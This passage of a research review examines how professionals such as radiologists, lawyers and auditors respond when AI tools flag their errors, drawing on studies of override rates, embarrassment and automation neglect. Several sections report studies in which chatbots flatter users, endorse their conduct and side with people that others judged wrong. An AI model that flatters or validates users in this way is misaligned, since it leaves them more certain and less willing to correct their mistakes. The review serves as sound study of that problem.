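A hospital that is liable for its doctors also pays when jurors judge them more harshly for overriding a flag. A log of overridden flags may also show that staff ignored good warnings for months while the hospital did nothing. A firm's written rules can also make it look bad. Mondaq notes that Goldberg Segalla had once required its IT department and leadership to approve any use of AI in briefs, but by the time of the fake citation it required only that lawyers review the output meticulously. Several of its lawyers had published articles on the danger of using AI without checking it.

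A firm that responds by keeping no log cannot work out its heed rate, so it cannot tell whether the tool is worth paying for. It also has no way to find the clinicians who need help. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tracks ignored alerts partly for this purpose. American firms cannot safely delete such records once they expect a lawsuit, so they have to decide when they set the tool up whether to keep them. Firms that buy candid AI to reduce errors may still ask the vendor for short retention periods, and professionals are likely to want the same.

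### Being corrected in front of a patient

Few corrections end in court. More often the professional loses some standing with whoever is watching, and this embarrassment is part of her cost per flag in the model. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) measured this with 166 online participants, who watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and imagined that they were the patient. In one version, the technician consulted a reference book when he was in doubt. In another he asked an AI, and in the third an AI monitored the whole scan and spoke up unprompted. About half the participants saw him make two mistakes and the rest saw none. He corrected every mistake, the scan always succeeded, and the AI was always right.

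People still trusted the professional less when they saw mistakes, even though the AI tool had caught them and nobody had been harmed. Kim and colleagues combined these results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advisers, for 323 participants in all. Trust in the professional averaged 68 out of 100 among people who saw mistakes and 79 among those who saw none. Trust in the AI did not change detectably.

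Participants also rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored him automatically (5.71 out of 7) than when he asked for its help (4.99) or used the book (4.61). Even after the automatic AI had corrected him twice, he scored 5.26, higher than the 4.78 for a technician who made no mistakes but kept turning to the book. Fewer than 30 people gave each of these last two ratings, so the difference may be chance, and using a book may simply have seemed amateurish. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that being visibly corrected is always humiliating.

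The technician who asked for help did not score detectably better than the one with the book. In written comments, some participants saw the request as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. In the advising experiment, none of the three arrangements detectably changed perceived expertise. Kim and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and others, which found that patients thought less of doctors who used computerised diagnostic support. Kim's participants were not real patients and could not judge the scan themselves. A partner who can read the contract may be less forgiving of an associate whom the AI corrects.

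If the automatic check does help, a firm can run it on everyone's work so that no professional has to be seen asking for it. One participant also suggested sending the alerts to the technician's own screen, so that he could present the correction as a routine final check. That would spare him the embarrassment in the room, but the log would still contain both alerts.

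## Whether users prefer AI that agrees with them

A professional may prefer an agreeable tool even when nobody else can see its notes. The model includes that preference in c, her cost per flag. Findings from two 2026 research projects seem to conflict on how strong the preference is. In one, people trusted an AI more when it took their side and said they were more willing to use it again. In the other, people liked an AI slightly less when the researchers made it more sycophantic, and advice from the ordinary version moved their choices away from what they were first inclined to do.

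### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often 11 leading models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, the models approved 49% more often than members of the public replying online, who were not trained advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. They chose only posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

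They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. About 1,600 imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or shared the forum's verdict. The other 800 recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either backed them or didn't. Those who talked to the chatbot that backed them rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects on people who only imagined the dispute were larger, at up to 62% and 28%.

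Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They reported 6–9% more trust in the AI that gave them and rated their likelihood of returning to it with a similar question 13% higher. These differences are roughly half a point on the seven-point scales. The likelihood of returning is a stated intention, since nobody tracked whether people came back.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. This probably happens at work too. If the assistant tidies the associate's memo without mentioning clause 14, she may well assume it found nothing wrong.

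### Decisions with money attached

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each person ten decision tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing savings between a safe account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In 24 of the 30, real money depended on the choice, though usually only a few dollars.

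In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or talked for about three minutes with an ordinary or a more sycophantic version of a chatbot. The more sycophantic version had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus one sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree and to flatter in all 30 tasks. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. Without AI, people who leaned opposite ways made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

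In one conversation about paid counting jobs, for example, the user was leaning towards taking on more jobs. The chatbot's friendly reply first supported that leaning by saying that more jobs could bring in more money. It then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect once they are in the middle of it, which the user may not have considered. Conlon and Schwardmann think that such information outweighs the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people without AI. In tasks without a correct answer, moving away from the first leaning is not necessarily an improvement.

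With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the narrowing almost vanished, so people ended up about where they would have been without AI. This version also reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers. That combination should worry a firm, because a professional who is more certain has less reason to ask a colleague to check her work.

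Users did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% of users wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, though this difference could be chance. All three effects are tiny. The underlying model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were over five percentage points more likely to want it again. If that pattern held at work, a vendor might be able to make a tool more candid without losing users, provided the tool also became more capable.

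To check whether their chatbot was unusual, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments in each first reply. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Thirty-five were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the other version. Sycophancy had not clearly risen since 2024. But a first reply cannot show whether a model holds its position when the user insists, as the associate might if she were sure the contract was fine.

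The results surprised other researchers. In a survey of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further in the direction they already leaned. Only six expected the pattern that Conlon and Schwardmann found, in which AI advice moves people away from their leanings and sycophancy weakens this effect. The survey asked about certainty instead of choices in three yes-or-no tasks. On that measure the narrowing was 0.13 standard deviations rather than 0.22, still the opposite of what most experts predicted.

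Other research is less reassuring about accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and an AI then gave them another sequence. The rule was that all the numbers were even, so someone who guessed "goes up by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 would feel confirmed and learn nothing. When an ordinary chatbot supplied the sequences, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

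The chatbot in this number game could help only by choosing examples, so when it chose ones that agreed with the user, it had no other way to help. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could mention a drawback. An analyst who asks a tool for more cases that fit a pattern she believes in is closer to the number game, while one who asks what she should consider is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

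### Putting both results on one scale

The two projects disagree less than their headlines suggest, partly because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people more sure of themselves than a critical one does. They had no group without AI, so they cannot say whether it also leaves people more sure than thinking alone would. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that people stayed closer to their own view when the chatbot was more sycophantic. But they also had a group without AI, and compared with that group, the ordinary chatbot pulled people back from their leanings.

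The ratings can be reconciled in a similar way, because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving chatbot with a sycophantic one set to approve of users about as often as leading products do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an unusually flattering one. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions that covered the whole range, from disapproving to unusually flattering.

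| Experiment | More critical than ordinary AI | About as agreeable as ordinary AI | More agreeable than ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality, trust and wish to return | Higher on all three | No such version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No such version | Slightly more useful and enjoyable | Slightly lower on both |
| Naveed and Fain | Lower respect, satisfaction and trust | Higher on all three | No detectable difference from ordinary AI |

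On this reading, people rate an AI lower for being more critical than the products they know, but no higher for being more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing products may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. The same pattern could arise if people simply like what they are used to.

A firm that wants candid AI is asking its staff to switch from an ordinary tool to a more candid one. Neither the firm nor its staff gains much from a tool that flatters more than today's products, so vendors have little reason to build one. But users do seem to resist a move towards candour. In Naveed and Fain's study, average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.73 for the version told to put accuracy first. This gap of about half a point is several times larger than any effect Conlon and Schwardmann found from adding sycophancy.

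Part of the reason may be that candour unsettles people without always bringing a visible benefit. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, asked one of the versions for feedback and revised them. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the others, but an AI model rated their final emails no better. A complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task for criticism to make much difference. A candid tool would have more chance to help with a contract review.

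Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested more directly whether people prefer a middle level of agreement. Participants read descriptions of conflicts, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative (polite, mildly warm and supportive only to a limited extent), sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic. Across 1,003 valid questionnaires, trust in the AI and its perceived competence were higher at the neutral or affirmative levels than at the critical level, then fell at the two highest levels. The fall was especially visible for conflicts at work. This should encourage vendors who want a tool to be both candid and popular, because the best-rated replies were less flattering than the sycophantic ones and could still include balanced analysis. However, participants rated replies to conflicts that the researchers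 had chosen, and they did not have to act on any of them.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. A majority, 54.6%, picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Many people would choose differently if they were picking an AI to check a valuation.

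The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In a quarrel, the user's own conduct is being judged, and usually nothing happens later to prove them wrong. In a tax calculation, flattery doesn't help anyone reach the right figure. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people wanted AI help more often in complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often in moral and strategic ones. But the chatbot narrowed the gap between people's choices by about the same amount in moral tasks as in others, which suggests that subject doesn't explain everything. The moral tasks were mild, though. Deciding how much money to send a stranger doesn't involve defending something one has already done, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake.

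### What users say about flattery

When asked in general terms, people say they want the truth. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Many also complain about flattery once they notice it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update. One user quoted the praise with which the chatbot habitually greeted questions and wanted it to "Just answer the damn question directly". Another, who relied on ChatGPT to build a start-up, deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported them all, like a "yes man".

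Users found several ways to catch the chatbot flattering them. Some asked it about things they already knew well, such as the quality of their own writing. Others put the same question to a rival product or pretended to be a different person. A lawyer or an analyst could use any of these checks, though they take time. Noshin and colleagues also found users who wanted and valued affirmation, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. The researchers used 73 keywords related to sycophancy to find posts, so their sample overrepresents people who had noticed it and cared enough to write about it.

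People can sincerely complain about sycophantic AI and still rate it highly in experiments if they dislike only the sycophancy they recognise. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions as equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic.

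A neutral tone may make an AI's agreement harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues found that, among people who imagined a dispute, sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity more when the reply sounded machine-like than when it sounded warm and human. People may be wary of gushing praise but mistake agreement in sober prose for analysis. Legal and medical tools routinely write in sober prose, so a professional who prides herself on seeing through flattery may still miss a tool's agreement with her mistakes.

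### Professionals are largely missing from this evidence

Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both recruited American adults from the general public. Some of them may have been lawyers or nurses, but neither team asked them to judge professional work such as a contract or a scan. There seem to be very few experiments in which lawyers, clinicians, analysts or consultants rate an agreeable and a candid version of the same tool on their own kind of work. Yu and Rau's 502 questionnaires about conflicts at work come closest, but they covered disagreements between people, not checks on skilled work. Ben Long, the Mississippi doctor, told a reporter that he likes being challenged, but one doctor's account doesn't show what his colleagues prefer.

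It is hard to guess whether professionals would prefer agreement more or less than the public does. They know their subject, so they should be better at spotting empty praise, and they answer for their mistakes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than people who used it less, so experience with these tools does not seem to make people easier to flatter. But a doctor's diagnosis has more to do with her self-image than a $3 bonus does. When a tool contradicts her diagnosis, the exchange may feel more like the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' experiments than like estimating a tax bill.

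A project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may fill part of the gap. Raux and Zuo work there with Sinan Aral, the initiative's director, and LaMontagne describes three stages. The researchers first measure how sycophantic the leading models are, in both the content and tone of their answers. They then give people AI tools set to different levels of sycophancy and record how far the users' opinions move. Finally, they look at whether people's decisions get better or worse. The project focuses on economically important decisions, where facts matter more than in personal advice.

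The project might help separate the effects of agreement and tone, which Naveed and Fain could not do because their instructions changed both together. The MIT group treats the two as distinct and adjusts both in its AI's answers, but LaMontagne does not say whether it will change one while holding the other fixed, as separating their effects would require. The group also asks participants how confident they were at the start and how far they recognise the sycophancy. If people like a reassuring tone just as much when the content stays accurate, firms could have candid tools that their staff are happy to use. If they still rate the tool lower, they dislike the disagreement itself, and a more reassuring tone will not solve that. The group does not seem to have published any results yet.

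Its members already have an application in mind. LaMontagne reports that a tool might offer more encouragement to new hires who lack confidence, and less to an experienced manager who just wants the facts. A firm could accept either setting, since neither changes what the tool says about the contract. It would have more reason to worry if users could also adjust the content, because some would presumably choose to have the tool agree with them.

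## What professionals do when AI contradicts them

Ratings measure whether people like being contradicted, but a firm that has paid for a candid tool needs to know whether they act on it. When the note about clause 14 appears, the associate has already read the contract and reached a conclusion. She may not look at the note. If she does, she weighs it against her own reading and either corrects the memo or keeps her conclusion. After enough of these notes, she may stop opening them. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from radiology, where a doctor and an AI tool judge the same image and researchers can compare their answers.

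### Two readings of one scan

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, between 2012 and 2024. The hospital system began introducing an AI tool site by site in August 2019. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. When it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

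The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it served as a check on a reading already under way. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The 84% doesn't measure how often radiologists heeded the tool, because it includes clots they would have found alone and some flags that were wrong. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before they had the tool and 10.25% afterwards, so the tool either changed few diagnoses or added about as many as it removed.

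Radiologists seem much readier to accept the AI tool's negative results than its positive ones, but much of that difference probably comes from how rare clots are. In every 1,000 scans, the tool flagged about 107 and cleared about 893. Radiologists rejected 17 of the flags and diagnosed a clot in 16 of the cleared scans. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, but they affected about 16% of flagged scans and 2% of cleared ones.

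Negative results also deserve more trust than flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled tests in which tools of this kind detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of clot-free scans. If 100 of 1,000 patients had clots, such a tool would raise 88 correct flags and 126 false ones. Only 41% of its flags would be right, compared with more than 98% of its negative results. The hospitals' tool must have been more selective, since it flagged half as many scans, but clots were so rare that its negative results would still be right more often than its flags. The researchers did not test other explanations, such as the need to respond to an orange alert but not to a grey marker.

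Radiologists overrode 30% of the tool's flags in its first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Seniority made no clear difference. Agreement with flags ranged from 80.6% among the most senior quarter, who were more than 20 years out of medical school, to 87.2% among those six to ten years out. Women overrode 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, and the study does not explain why.

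Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or automation bias may have led them to stop checking. Their hospitals may also have encouraged them to agree with the tool to avoid liability for missed clots. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention all three possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but not decisive, because the tool and the radiologists disagreed on only about 3% of scans.

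Some radiologists also went back to disagreeing with the AI more often, which the average doesn't show. Those at the 95th percentile for overrides rejected about 65% of flags at the start, 30% in the second year and about 50% by the fifth. Some of this is probably noise, because the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. Rejecting three of those seven gives a rate of 43%.

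The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the highlighted image before signing the report. Those who did this for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of flags. Both the quarter who looked least (8% of alerts) and the quarter who looked most (45%) accepted about 81%. Those who looked least may be ignoring the tool, while those who looked most may be checking it closely enough to find its mistakes. A firm that looked only at override rates would treat the two groups alike, although it would presumably want to retrain the first and learn from the second.

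### How much weight the disagreement gets

Hospital records do not show what a radiologist thought before seeing an AI alert. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an experiment. The paper is a revision of work first circulated in 2023, and its core results date from that earlier work. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read old chest X-rays. Depending on the case, each radiologist saw the image alone, with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

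The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them. With the AI, radiologists' estimates were 18.3% closer to its predictions than without it, but on average they were no more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. In simplified form, their model is:

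log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its result would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both this evidence and their own opinion. The radiologists gave their own opinion close to full weight but gave the AI's evidence too little. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance automation neglect.

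They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, when the two overlap because both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an infection at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence, taken alone, would multiply those odds by six. If the evidence were entirely new to her, she should move to 60%. But if the AI is mostly reacting to a shadow she has already considered, so that what it adds only doubles the odds, she should move to 33%. If she instead treats the evidence as new but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she ends up at 38%, which is too high even though she underweighted the AI.

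The type of mistake matters to a firm because giving the AI too little weight does no harm on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a professional who makes only this mistake always does at least as well with the AI as without it, since she moves in the right direction but stops short. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can make her do worse. In their experiment, the AI helped radiologists when it gave a condition a very low probability. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain or when the radiologists were already confident that nothing was wrong. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

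It is hard to predict which professionals will benefit from AI. In 2024, Yu and others analyzed the same experiment and found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their skill without AI predicted how much it helped them. But *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) notes that the code for that analysis left out radiologists who were shown the AI's prediction in a separate step, the arrangement most like a flag on finished work.

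### Becoming less sure without changing the answer

A professional can take a contradiction seriously and still use her own judgement. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, re-analysed Agarwal and colleagues' data and found suggestive evidence that radiologists changed their estimates most when a fairly confident AI contradicted a strong opinion, and less when their opinion was middling. People with strong opinions have further to move, though they are often expected to be stubborn.

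In an experiment, Kovach and colleagues asked 377 Americans from the general public to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants estimated the probability, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their estimate. Across 60,252 judgements, they left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, often because the AI had agreed with them.

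In the formula that best fitted the pooled data, when the AI contradicts someone, their new estimate is 59% of the old one plus 41% of a fixed target. If the AI's verdict was "over", the target is a 68% chance of being over 21. Someone who had put the chance at 5% therefore moves to about 31% and still thinks the person is under 21. Someone who had put it at 40% moves less, to about 52%, but now thinks the person is over 21.

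In the associate's case, a note about clause 14 could lower her confidence in her reading from 95% to 70% without changing a word of the memo. The firm's log would record an override. Whether the note helped depends on what she does next, such as asking a colleague, adding a caveat or sending the memo anyway. A log that records only the final answer would not show which of these she did.

### Giving up on the tool

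Some professionals stop consulting the tool. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of radiologists. In the first, by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), doctors in two of the three departments using AI for diagnosis found its results so burdensome to deal with that they left them out of their final judgements. In the second, by Jussupow and others (2021), experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

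If the effort of weighing advice drives people away, a tool that sometimes stays silent might keep them. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 online participants, who did not have to be licensed professionals. Each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments, and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's advice. Every question had two equally good options. One group received advice on every question. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available" on two of the middle questions, which the researchers had chosen at random.

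On the last two questions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's own answer. The researchers counted the top 30% in self-rated financial skill as experts. Among the experts, 38.2% accepted the recommendation if they had received advice throughout, and 53.3% did if the AI had sometimes withheld advice. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that drop could be due to chance.

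Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Among wrong answers, where acceptance is a true heed rate, the self-rated experts in both groups started at about the same level (57% and 61%). After the AI began withholding advice from one group, the heed rate was 67% in that group but fell to 41% in the group that received constant advice. These figures come from only 182 answers. If the effect held at work, a vendor could drop more than a third of a tool's correct flags at random and professionals would still correct more errors. A real tool would do better because it would drop its weakest flags first.

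One group saw nothing, while the other saw a recommendation to switch to the second good option, even if their own answer was already good. The comparison is therefore not quite between advice and silence, and the advice is more like a pedantic colleague's than a candid one's. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether the number of disagreements explained the decline and found no sign that it did.

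They trace the effect to the burden of reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts who sometimes received no advice reported less of this burden, at 2.14 on a five-point scale against 2.64. But the reduced burden accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point gain in acceptance. Their statistical model also assumed that any other effect was the same for experts and non-experts, so it cannot show where the rest of the gain came from. Participants rated the burden only after finishing, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

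If a lawyer's AI tool leaves out its weaker doubts, the lawyer needs to know, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often interpret neutrality as approval.

Some professionals are not free to stop using an AI that contradicts them. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at an advertising company that had built an AI into their work. The tool scores each design on how well it should perform, and the designers revise their work in response. They found it efficient, but its scores sometimes conflicted with their judgement and professional norms. Ogawa and colleagues cite an earlier case in which manual workers who disliked a new data tool built an informal workaround. The nearest equivalent for a lawyer is to paste a memo into her own AI account.

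### Auditors, forecasters and lawyers

In auditing, the AI often contradicts the client rather than the professional. In an experiment published in 2022, Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence against a client's complex accounting estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist. A firm that buys such a tool to make its staff more sceptical could therefore find that they press clients less.

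This does not seem to reflect a general dislike of advice from machines. Kovach and colleagues plotted data from an earlier experiment in which researchers labelled identical advice as human or AI, and members of the public responded to both in much the same way. Unlike the public, auditors have to defend a correction to the client, and a specialist's opinion may be easier to defend than a program's output. If so, an AI tool that presents its evidence in a form auditors can show clients would reduce the problem.

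For finance, the closest evidence concerns forecasters. Logg and others (2019), cited by Wolczynski and colleagues, found that professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Financial professionals also wait a long time, sometimes years, to learn whether they were right. A radiologist whose patient returns for another scan finds out sooner. This is one reason to doubt that overrides would fall in an investment bank as they did at the American hospitals.

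Experiments in law tend to compare the speed and quality of work done with and without AI, so they don't measure how lawyers respond when AI disagrees with their conclusions. Lawyers may handle an objection better than radiologists handle a probability, because some objections are easy to check. The note about clause 14 points to a sentence that the associate can read in a minute. If she finds that the clause says what the tool claimed, she does not need to know how accurate the tool usually is. Whether a court would find a term reasonable is much harder to check, and on questions like that a lawyer might discount the AI as the radiologists did.

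### Why professionals resist

Professionals may override a correct flag because they overrate their own judgement, because checking it is tiring, because being corrected threatens their standing, or because they have good reason to doubt the tool. Each reason requires a different response from the firm, but a count of overrides doesn't show which one applies. Researchers can separate these reasons only by varying one factor at a time.

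| Explanation | What should reduce overrides | A design that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Showing professionals how often they are wrong | Record their confidence before the flag and compare it with their accuracy |
| Effort | Fewer flags, or flags that are quicker to check | Vary the number of flags or the checking time, with the tool's accuracy fixed |
| Threat to standing | Keeping flags private | Show the same flag privately to some and in front of a colleague to others |
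| Justified doubt | A better tool, or evidence that it is good | Vary the tool's accuracy and see whether overrides fall on the wrong flags |

Some evidence supports overconfidence as an explanation for why people discount AI advice. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the AI an average weight of 34%. That weight was about three percentage points lower for every ten points of extra confidence in their own judgement, on a 100-point scale. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people's response to withheld advice depended on how skilled they thought they were, not on how accurate they were. But the radiologists' confidence was partly justified, since those who were sure that nothing was wrong did worse once they saw the AI's prediction.

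The case for effort rests mainly on the withheld-advice experiment, in which self-rated experts grew less receptive even though every recommendation was sound. Evidence from working radiologists is weaker. At the American hospitals, radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% during the day. Tiredness would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, though the difference could be chance. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, paying some radiologists for accuracy made no detectable difference, so unwillingness to try does not explain their errors. This result leaves open whether hundreds of alerts a month would wear them down.

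Concern for their standing cannot be the whole reason professionals discount AI either. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists worked on old cases, with no patient or partner watching and no lawsuit to fear, and they still gave the AI too little weight. But a tool can threaten someone's sense of their profession even in private. Ogawa and colleagues cite a study of a bank where AI took over lending decisions from loan consultants, which unsettled how the consultants saw their role. A tool that only adds a note to a memo is much less threatening.

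Professionals who resist AI are most likely to say that their doubts are justified, and sometimes they are right. Overrides fell at the American hospitals, as one would expect if radiologists began with reasonable doubts and lost them as the tool proved reliable. But telling people about a tool's accuracy may not be enough to settle their doubts. Kovach and colleagues gave about half their participants the AI's accuracy figures, and these participants updated their estimates much as the others did. Radiologists with well-founded doubts would also resist the AI when its predictions were uncertain, but those were the predictions that misled the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

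This evidence supports miscalibration (giving the wrong relative weights to one's own view and the AI's) more strongly than wounded pride. Effort probably matters more as flags accumulate. The missing experiment would run for months and vary the number and visibility of flags among licensed professionals who do the same work every day.

### When an override is right

A professional is right to override an AI's flag if she gives it proper weight and her view still favours her original decision. That depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a doctor should act as if a condition is present when its odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a clot is 20 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat whenever the chance of a clot is above about 5%. She would therefore be wrong to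 override a flag that she was 90% sure was false, because a 10% chance of a clot is above that threshold.

The same reasoning shows when it makes sense to dismiss a flag without checking it. In the earlier single-case model, a check costs the professional $100, and she bears $500 of the loss from an uncorrected error. If a check always settles whether the flag is correct, checking is worthwhile for her when the flag has more than a 20% chance of being correct. The firm pays $50 for a check and bears $6,000 of the loss, so its threshold is 0.8%. In the original example, 24% of the flags she receives are correct, so she should check them, but her more skilled colleague should not, because about 6% of that colleague's flags are correct.

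Professionals have the best grounds for overriding an AI tool when they have information the tool lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, patient histories that the AI had not used improved radiologists' accuracy. Earlier, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that radiologists were no better on average than algorithms at reading the same chest X-rays, but for three of the five conditions studied, at least two of the radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. A firm that made its staff follow every flag would lose that advantage.

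Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provide rare evidence on whether radiologists were right to override an AI tool. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the tool's flag. On that scan, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot in 65.4% of cases and that there was one in 30.8%. This is weak evidence that about two thirds of these overrides were right. The percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first. Patients who return for another scan are also likely to be the ones still feeling ill.

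The opposite override, in which the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found, is even harder to judge. In 54.2% of these cases, neither found a clot on the follow-up scan. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment she ordered may have dissolved a real clot. Even when both had found a clot at first, both found one again in only 36.1% of follow-up scans.

The associate is better able to justify her decision. If she knows that a later amendment deleted clause 14, she can correctly override the note in seconds. If she adds a one-line reason, the vendor can also learn that its tool does not read amendments.

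## What professionals do when AI is wrong

The associate could override the note about clause 14 in seconds because she knew about the amendment. If she only half remembered it, couldn't find it before six o'clock, and rewrote the memo to match the note, the tool would have turned correct advice into wrong advice. Researchers have tested how often professionals defer to AI like this, mostly by planting errors in its output.

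### Wrong scores on mammograms

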